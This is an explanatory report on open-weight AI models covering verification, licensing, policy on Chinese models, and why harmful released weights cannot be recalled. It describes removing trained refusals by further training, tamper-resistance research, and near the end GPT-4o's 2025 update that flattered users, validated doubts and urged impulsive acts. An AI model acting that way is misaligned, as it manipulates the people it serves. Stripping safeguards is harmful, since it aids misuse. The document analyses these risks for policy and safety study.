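A holder can check the weights themselves much more conclusively. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one weight out of 27 billion produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the novelist records the hash when he downloads his model, he can compute it again in ten years and, if the two match, be sure that the file has not changed. If the developer published the hash, he can also confirm that he has the file the developer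 released.

The hash covers only the file, not the software or the sampling settings. It also does not show that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents quantized models in public collections that do not function at all, and a perfect copy of a broken file has the correct hash. Quantizing changes the hash, so the hash of a 4-bit file cannot show that it came from Meta's original. Someone has to repeat the quantization and check whether the result matches bit for bit, as Liu and Tsai did in work that *Broken on Arrival* cites.

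A hash is least useful to a host's customers, because the host can publish the correct one and answer requests with another model. Stronger schemes exist, such as TOPLOC, in which the host commits to fingerprints of the network's intermediate results for others to check later. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that these schemes need the host's cooperation. Full mathematical proofs of a model's calculations were also far too slow when Gao and colleagues reviewed them. One method took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition network.

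### Why scientists want the weights

Researchers have a stricter need than the novelist for a model that stays the same, because others must be able to repeat their experiments. Michaelov and colleagues describe three obstacles to repeating experiments on hosted products.

A provider's product may change or disappear. On a test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are now gone, so nobody can rerun the comparison. Researchers also cannot tell whether a result comes from the model or from a hidden prompt or filter around it. If the product returns only text, they cannot see the probabilities behind it. Someone studying how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis needs those probabilities, because the confidence the model states may not match them.

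Open weights remove the first two obstacles for anyone who can run the model, and they also provide the missing probabilities. A provider could also deal with the first obstacle by guaranteeing long-term access to exact versions, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did so with adequate assurances.

The argument does not apply to every use of AI in science. One recorded success is enough to show that some AI system can do a task. A proof or program that people can check is just as good if the model that wrote it no longer exists. Repeating a result also does not make it general. An experiment on a model from 2023 might come out the same way every time and still reveal nothing about models from 2026.

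Most research doesn't need a model to repeat its answers word for word. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time in one study, a second team can generate new answers and compare the rates. The team needs the same weights, template and settings, but small rounding differences will rarely matter.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its retrained version

A copy of the weights also keeps whatever behavior the developer trained into the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1. On subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan, R1 often refused to answer or gave the Chinese government's position.

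Some of the censorship came from DeepSeek's app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on the company's servers that interrupted or overwrote answers on sensitive topics. A downloaded copy of the model doesn't include these filters, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) reported that the censorship seemed to be absent when people ran the model themselves.

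Later work contradicted that. *R1dacted* (2025) studied censorship in the model itself and assembled 10,030 prompts that triggered it. The researchers also tested these prompts on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that had contributed to R1's training, using Microsoft's servers instead of DeepSeek's. V3 censored about 13% of them. A lower rate is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 censored, but it suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training.

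*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that when a 70-billion-weight version of R1 refused a question, its reasoning often ended as soon as it began. Cutting the reasoning short did not cause the refusals on its own, since the model refused only three out of 100 harmless questions when researchers did this. Anyone who stored a copy of R1 to protect themselves from DeepSeek's later decisions therefore also kept these refusals, which came from an earlier DeepSeek decision.

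Unlike users of DeepSeek's app, holders of the weights could change the model. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, wanted R1's reasoning without the censorship, according to eWeek. It trained the model further, called the result R1 1776 and published the new weights. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged whether answers were evasive. The retrained model did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning.

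Perplexity ran these tests itself and decided what counted as a straight answer. A user who switches to R1 1776 replaces some of DeepSeek's choices with Perplexity's. But people who kept the original R1 can run both models and compare them.

Perplexity gave its version of R1 a new name, so customers could tell it was different. A less transparent host could retrain a model and keep selling it under the original name. Gao and colleagues' test detected even light fine-tuning more than half the time, but someone has to run it. DeepSeek could not stop Perplexity from training the refusals out of R1, and a developer also cannot stop a holder of the weights from removing refusals that keep a model from helping to build a weapon.

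## Who can store, run and lawfully use a copy

Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Anyone with a large enough disk can download them, but very few people own a machine that can run the model. To keep running a copy whatever the provider decides, a holder needs suitable hardware, and most organizations also need a legal right to use the files.

### How much memory a model needs

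A computer normally loads all of a model's weights into memory before it produces any text. The space they need is

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights, which developers usually call parameters, and b is the number of bits each one takes up. Dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. At 4 bits, a common setting for home use, a weight takes up half a byte.

| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits | A machine that can hold the 4-bit version |
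|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion (the novelist's Qwen) | 13.5 GB | 54 GB | A laptop with 24 GB of memory or more |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 240 GB | One 80 GB data-center chip, or a desktop computer whose graphics chip can use 128 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips |

The actual files are somewhat larger than 4 bits per weight would give. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB. K3's 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 TB. Moonshot probably keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, which would explain the rest.

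According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the weights, most of K3's network consists of 896 "experts" per layer, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. This makes K3 much faster but no smaller, since all the weights must be available in case the next token needs different experts. Quantization doesn't shrink it much either, because Moonshot already trained K3 to run at 4 bits.

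The machine also needs working memory for the text. The network stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. In Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, these results take up about 131 KB per token. A 5,000-word chapter has roughly 6,500 tokens and adds 0.85 GB, while a 100,000-word novel adds 17 GB, four times the size of the 4-bit weights. A laptop that can handle any single chapter may be unable to handle the whole book. Newer designs need less memory. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, the stored results stay the same size however long the text gets.

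The novelist with the laptop pays only for electricity to run a model. K3 needs a server that *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, calls too expensive for many teams to own. Suppose one costs $400,000. When K3 was released, hosted services typically charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, comments on one chapter would cost about ten cents, even if the model produced 5,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. The novelist would have to submit about four million chapters before the hosting fees matched the price of the server, not counting the server's electricity and repairs.

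Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concludes that running a model in-house generally makes economic sense for organizations with heavy, sustained use. Others can run a smaller, lower-quality model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. Mozilla also surveyed 1,411 developers about the difficulties of open models, and the most common answer, given by 27%, was the cost of infrastructure or computing.

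### Depending on a host

Storing a model is far cheaper than running it. K3 fits on a single 2 TB drive, so someone who can't afford the server to run it can still keep a copy and rent chips by the hour if their usual service disappears. If the rental company cut them off, they could take the same files to another.

Most people who want a large open-weight model will use a third-party host rather than run a copy themselves. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Third-party hosts can change a model's settings, and the same model already gives different answers on different hosts.

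A host can also drop the model for commercial reasons. K3's weights occupy an expensive server even when no one is sending requests, so once most customers have moved to a newer model, the host earns more by running that model on the server instead. The customers who then lose access to K3 are likely to be the ones who wanted nothing to change.

They are still better off than the first novelist, because they can switch hosts. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, no other company could offer it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A week later Moonshot published the weights, and Willison found seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter that day. Competition also limits what a developer can charge.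 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, but other hosts of its models were free to charge less.

Switching hosts works only while somebody offers the model. If demand disappears, every host may drop it within a few months, and a customer will then need the files. Anyone relying on this protection should download them while it is still easy, even if they have no machine to run them on.

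### What the licenses allow

A license is the developer's permission to use the files. The Apache License 2.0, a software license that developers now often apply to models, grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright license. It also grants a patent license, which ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the licensed work. A developer can release the next version under stricter terms but cannot withdraw permission for a version already released under Apache.

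Meta's Llama licenses give users less secure rights. Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaches any of its terms, which include an acceptable use policy, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta cannot do this merely because it changes its mind, but users must comply with the terms for as long as they keep the model.

Moonshot's license terms have become stricter. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT license, but added a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 license, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically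 low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Moonshot can no longer switch K3 off, but under that clause a large host needs its agreement to offer the model. This affects people who use K3 through such a host, but not a novelist, or a hospital that runs K3 for its own staff.

Even an irrevocable copyright license may not cover every right that applies to a model. Copyright, database rights and trade secrets can all apply, and these rights differ from country to country (White, 2025, *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*). White, who works at the Linux Foundation, recommends OpenMDW, a license written for models that grants permission under all of these rights. However, a user who starts a patent lawsuit over the model loses the license.

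A developer also cannot license rights that belong to someone else. US officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Fable 5, a practice called *distillation*. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much influence on K3. The article recommends that any company with such a complaint take it to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can bar infringing products from the market. If the agency barred K3, Moonshot's license would be no defense.

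A downloaded model keeps working after its user loses the right to use it. If Meta terminated the novelist's license for a Llama model and he was willing to break the law, he could keep using his copy unless Meta discovered that he still had it and took him to court. A hospital's lawyers and insurers would be very unlikely to let it use a model without a license, so losing the license would be almost as bad for it as losing the files. Institutions that obey the law therefore need a lasting license as well as a lasting copy.

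### The US debate over Chinese models

Governments can also restrict the use of a model, whatever its license allows. In 2025 the Trump administration considered several measures against Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. These included putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List (a trade blacklist), using the department's powers over supply chains, and having security agencies warn companies against the models. A proposed executive order would have let US companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who favored light regulation stopped all of these plans.

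In June 2026, a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, Moonshot unveiled K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and officials again discussed restrictions. They also considered sanctions, a declaration of national emergency to restrict commercial dealings, a ban on government use, and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a post by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in cases of large-scale covert distillation.

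An outright ban would have been difficult to enforce because copies would have stayed in circulation. Tom's Hardware notes that a company can run one in a data center with no outside connection, where regulators can hardly tell which model it is using. Companies also fine-tune, quantize and distill models until nobody can clearly separate the Chinese model from an American one. The Entity List is a strange tool for such a ban because it mainly controls what Americans may send to a foreign company, and downloading a file sends the company nothing.

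Hosts are much easier to regulate than files because there are far fewer of them, they have customers and bank accounts, and many are American. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosts are an effective chokepoint for K3 because the model is too large for most users to run without them. The K3 license also requires a large US host to have an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could make it illegal to sign one. A government would find it much harder to restrict a small model that runs on a laptop.

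The administration backed down after industry protests, including an open letter, and turned to making American models more competitive. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, describes this as a retreat for now. A White House framework for voluntary safety reviews then stated that nothing in it restricts open models after release, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* called the question of Chinese models "far from resolved".

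Congress has since taken up narrower restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October. A House bill of October 1 would stop federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Under that definition, R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, would probably count as a DeepSeek model.

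Neither proposal would stop a private person from keeping a copy, but a software company with government customers might have to give up a model it could otherwise run for years.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced American chips (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule does not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models. Four days later, a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

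### How a frozen copy ages

Even a holder who keeps the hardware, files and legal rights has a model that contains no information about events after its training. This is a serious limitation for questions about tax law, though it hardly affects comments on dialect spellings. The holder can add newer information without changing the weights by pasting recent documents into the conversation or attaching a search tool.

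The programs that run models also change quickly, and their developers have little reason to keep supporting an architecture that few people still use. A new operating system or chip may not run the old program. A holder can save the old program along with the weights, but it will get no security updates, so it is safest on a machine without an internet connection. If that machine breaks, a programmer with a full description of the architecture could write a new program for the same weights. This work would probably be too expensive for a novelist, though a hospital could pay for it.

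Newer models overtake a stored copy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind because 29 days had passed since its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

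By this measure, a frozen copy falls another day behind every day. Open-weight models as a group stay within a few months of closed models only because developers keep releasing new open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026, with a gap in scores about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can complete.

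The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. Raschka also points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

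How much a copy's age matters depends on its use. A novelist's model comments on chapters as well as it did on the day he downloaded it, but a hospital's security team has to use its old model to defend against attackers who may be using newer ones.

Holders who want a newer model need a successor with open weights, and no license obliges a developer to publish one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight releases on which Meta has four of the first seven entries, from February 2023 to July 2024, and none in the next two years. OpenAI appears once, in August 2025. Other developers, most of them Chinese, took Meta's place, and in the autumn of 2026 two American companies, Amazon and the startup Reflection AI, released new models. Holders have always had another model to move to, but a model from another developer behaves differently, so switching would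 bring the kind of change that they kept a copy to avoid.

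## Why harmful behavior in released weights cannot be recalled

Someone who keeps an old model to avoid unwanted changes also misses the developer's corrections. How much this matters depends on the fault and whom it harms.

### One fault in two systems

Suppose a developer hosts a language model and has also released its weights. Two hospitals use the model to summarize patients' notes. One pays for the hosted service, and the other runs its own copy. A nurse discovers that the model sometimes reads "µg" as "mg", so a dose in micrograms appears a thousand times too large in the summary.

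On its own servers, the developer can start correcting the fault that afternoon by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to write out all units. A few days later it adds a filter that holds back summaries with implausible doses, and after a month it replaces the weights with retrained ones. The first hospital gets these fixes without doing anything. If the developer has kept records, it can also work out which customers received summaries with wrong doses and warn them.

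For the second hospital, the developer publishes version 1.1 and a warning about version 1.0. Someone at the hospital then has to see the warning, download the new version, test it on the hospital's own notes and install it. The developer can't know whether anyone did. It also can't reach people who use models built on version 1.0. A software company may have fine-tuned that version for dentists who have never heard of the original, and the company would have to repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.1 to remove the fault. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many applications are built on a few open-weight models, one flaw can make many of those applications fail in the same way.

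The second hospital, however, can run both versions side by side. If 1.1 turns out to leave out allergies, the hospital can stay with 1.0 and check the doses by hand. The first hospital gets the repair together with whatever else the developer changed.

### Who has a reason to update

The second hospital wants the correction because it doesn't want to harm its patients or be sued by them. Now suppose that version 1.0 also helps people break into hospital networks, and that 1.1 refuses to. Of 10,000 holders, 50 use the model for break-ins. If 95% of the others install 1.1, about 500 copies with the dosing fault remain in use, and the developer can lower that number with reminders. All 50 intruders keep version 1.0 despite any reminders, and other criminals may even learn from the announcement which version to look for. The developer could truthfully report that 94.5% of holders had updated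 while the number of break-ins stayed the same.

The novelist with the laptop might also ignore version 1.1 because he likes the comments he gets now. The developer hears from neither him nor an intruder, so it cannot tell them apart.

The developer also cannot count on the refusals it trained into the model before release, because anyone with the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to do this, and worry mainly about the highly motivated minority.

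### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented case concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The company Runway released its weights in October 2022. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, reports that Runway built on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and that another company, Stability AI, supplied computing power.

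The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion pictures and captions on the web. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the indexed images with databases of known abuse material, so they did not have to view any. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that the search found more than 3,200 suspected images, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that outside organizations confirmed about a third of them.

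That is roughly one suspected image in 1.8 million, and nobody has measured how much these images contributed to the model's abilities. The Stanford group thought the images probably had some influence. Thorn adds that a model can produce abusive images by combining what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. If so, removing the illegal images before training would have been necessary but not sufficient to prevent the model from producing abusive ones.

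The evidence about the model's use is firmer. Thorn and the Stanford group reported in June 2023 that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images. In 2024, Thorn found that models derived from it were still the most popular tools for this in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Photorealistic AI images made up only about 1% of the abuse files shared in a sample of these communities, but the proportion of AI images that looked like photographs rose from 66% to 82.8% between Thorn's two analyses. Such images make it harder for investigators to identify children who are in danger.

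LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. These changes could improve future models but had no effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights had been on people's disks since 2022. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero.

Runway removed its own copy from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. Thorn found that GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had apparently done nothing similar.

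Copies also remained on Hugging Face. The page for its *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* lists one file with the same hash as Runway's original. The novelist can use a matching hash to confirm that nobody has altered his model, but here the match means that the exact model Runway withdrew is still in circulation. The page gives harmless reasons for keeping it, such as testing old software.

### The successor that users passed over

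Stability AI released a more restricted model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, long before Runway's removal. It had filtered adult images out of the training data. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the variants of each Stable Diffusion generation that users had fine-tuned and shared on Civitai, and searched the site for adult images made with them.

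| Generation | Adult images in the training data | Variants tagged as adult | Adult variants per other variant | Search hits for adult images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | Little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | Apparently included again | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

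These figures cover adult content in general, most of which may be legal, so they do not measure abuse. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and less adult use, but the difference between 37,075 and 186 exaggerates the filter's effect. The ratios imply that users made about 75,000 other variants of the first generation and fewer than 1,000 of the second, so they avoided Stable Diffusion 2.x for nearly everything. On Reddit, people complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. The fall in the ratio from 0.49 to 0.20 is better evidence that filtering worked.

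Users could refuse the new version for any reason because they still had the old one. This protected the novelist, an artist who disliked the second generation's pictures, and someone making abuse images alike. The developer's next major model was apparently less restricted again, so users' freedom to keep using the old version may also have discouraged the developer from filtering.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that modified versions of open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer model family, made to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many were evidently for making sexual images without consent. After Civitai banned models of real people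 in May 2025, users archived over 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Hosting a model on a company's servers does not by itself prevent such abuse. Kamachee and colleagues report that in late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. xAI could change the feature for everyone at once, which no one can do with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that control helps only if the provider is willing to use it.

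### What developers can do before release

Because later corrections may not reach everyone, the developer of an open-weight model has to prevent as much harm as it can before release, and delaying release gives it more time to do so. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because others cannot bring out knowledge that the model never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 6.9 billion weights, some trained on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. It measured how well each model resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in. Bengio and colleagues put the filtered models' resistance at ten times that of models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks, but it might weaken useful skills close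 to the filtered subject, since people who develop vaccines need some of the same biology.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies in the conversation or that a search tool finds. It also seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing insults. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing harmful data does not guarantee slow relearning, and that the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear. A developer therefore cannot treat good results against one set of attacks as proof that a model will resist other attacks.

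Even when filtering works, it may cancel only part of what a more capable model gains. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a new model's training, and this cuts the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If its predecessor scored 30%, filtering has removed only 10 of the 60 points the new model would have gained, even though it doubled the share of tasks the model fails. Someone choosing between the two for an attack would still pick the new one. Hacking is hard to filter because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming, which customers want the model to be good at.

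A developer can also test how dangerous a model becomes when someone modifies it for misuse, which testing only the version it plans to publish would miss. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models to run such tests, and trained versions of them to carry out malicious tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that these versions did not reach its "high" threshold for dangerous capability. It also judged that the models were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, and released them in August.

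Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach sensible on its face but object that it relies on a changing standard and on OpenAI's own rules, without outside oversight. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. This does not refute OpenAI's tests, which assumed it would happen, but it shows that the assumption was necessary. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

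Many developers report much less. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and asked their developers for more information. They found no mention of gradual release, safeguards added after training, or tests on fine-tuned versions. Only one developer replied, so some may have done more than they reported.

Gradual release lets a developer find faults while it can still correct them for everyone. The Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Researchers are also trying to train models in separate modules, so that a developer can withhold a dangerous module and release the rest. According to the framework, this has worked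 only at small scale so far.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft and its co-signatories argue in their July 24 letter that openness may make people safer even though developers lose control of released weights. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and open weights let many teams look for weaknesses and repair them. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a society that relies on a few of them has what the signatories call "single points of failure".

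The argument about defenders is strongest for software. A hospital's security team can run an open model on its own code without sending the code to anyone. Once the team patches a vulnerability the model finds, attackers with the same model can't exploit it. The maintainers of a widely used program can protect even more people, because everyone who installs their patch benefits. But an attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability, and hospitals are often slow to install patches. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how quickly they install patches as well as how quickly they find vulnerabilities.

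A thousand teams may examine an open model and find that the model itself helps with break-ins, and one of them may train a better version, but the 50 intruders will still keep the old one. The signatories cite the history of open-source software to support their case, but users of a faulty program usually want the repair because the fault exposes them to attack.

The point about single failures had a recent example. Six weeks earlier, one government order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for every customer. Closed weights can also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. They warn that thieves could remove a leading model's safeguards, and no one could recall the stolen copies either.

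Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published a few days after the letter, disputes two of the letter's claims. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is a pandemic virus that a model might help attackers make. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested in trials, manufactured and delivered. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, as the best case.

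This is a prediction about future models. Amodei calls it a worry and says rigorous tests before release should settle the question. He opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The tests he wants would have to apply worldwide, since an untested model from any country could spread everywhere. That would require China's agreement, which he thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

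Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, and Together AI, which hosts such models. They also include OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed, so a company's business does not fully predict its position.

### Marginal risk

The dispute is partly about what to compare a released model with. Its *marginal risk* is the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools:

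marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose that criminals would break into 100 hospitals a year using existing tools, and 103 if a new model were also available. They might use the new model in 60 of those 103 break-ins because it is convenient. Its marginal risk is the three additional break-ins a year. Blaming it for all 60 would overstate its effect, but it would also be wrong to conclude that it adds nothing because criminals had other tools.

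Developers can estimate part of this risk by comparing a model with those already available. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Switzerland, describes tests in which evaluators used Swiss court decisions to write requests for help with sexual abuse. With its safeguards removed, the model was no more helpful with these requests than modified models of the same size that anyone could already download. By this test, withholding Apertus 1.5 would have protected hardly anyone from this kind of abuse. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it judged that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

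Before 2022, making a realistic fake photograph took skill and time, so the first releases of Stable Diffusion probably added a great deal of harm. By August 2024 there were so many copies that adding or removing one on Hugging Face made little difference, except to casual users who would not look elsewhere. But the same reasoning could be used to justify every new copy, and if all the sites that host the model followed it, none would remove theirs. Kamachee and colleagues reject the similar argument that safeguards on new models are pointless once unsafe ones exist. A new model may be far more realistic or easier to use, and even imperfect barriers reduce harm.

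Small increases in risk also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of 20 successive releases raises the expected number of attacks by 4%, the total grows by a factor of 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2, even though each developer could correctly report a small marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues' phrase "moving target" is apt because every release becomes part of the standard for judging the next. The framework recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each new model.

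An open-weight model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other available tools, can rise after release even if the model does not change. Suppose that a hosted model and a new open-weight model both help with break-ins. On the day of release, the open-weight model adds little risk because intruders can already use the hosted one. If the provider corrects the hosted model a month later, the open-weight model then gives intruders help they could not otherwise get. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore has to account for the fact that hosted models may become safer while downloaded copies stay the same.

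The same test applies to the signatories' claims about defense. Open weights help defenders only if they provide something defenders lack, and many security teams can already pay for a strong hosted model. The added benefit is greatest for teams that are not allowed to send their code to another company, cannot afford the hosted service or find that its filters block legitimate work. That benefit could be large, but the letter does not estimate it.

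Amodei points out that nobody can withdraw released weights, so a mistake in them would be permanent, but this doesn't establish how likely or serious the mistake would be. For a small model that comments on novels about as well as dozens of others, permanence would do almost no harm. The framework therefore recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones and the most intensive checks for any that surpass them. The best open-weight models fall in between, as they are released less than a year after closed models of similar ability. Those closed models may have had filters and monitoring from the start, so attackers may not have been able to use their most dangerous abilities until an open-weight model had the same abilities without those controls.

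## The dispute over keeping GPT-4o

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. When the company retired it, thousands of people protested, and some asked for a copy. Other people were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. A release would have let satisfied users keep the model permanently, along with any faults OpenAI was trying to correct.

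### From the flattering update to the last shutdown date

GPT-4o changed several times while keeping its name. An update released on April 24 and 25, 2025 made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

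Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. On Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had published the new weights on Friday, April 25, it could have withdrawn them only from its own service, and anyone who liked the flattery could have kept using that version.

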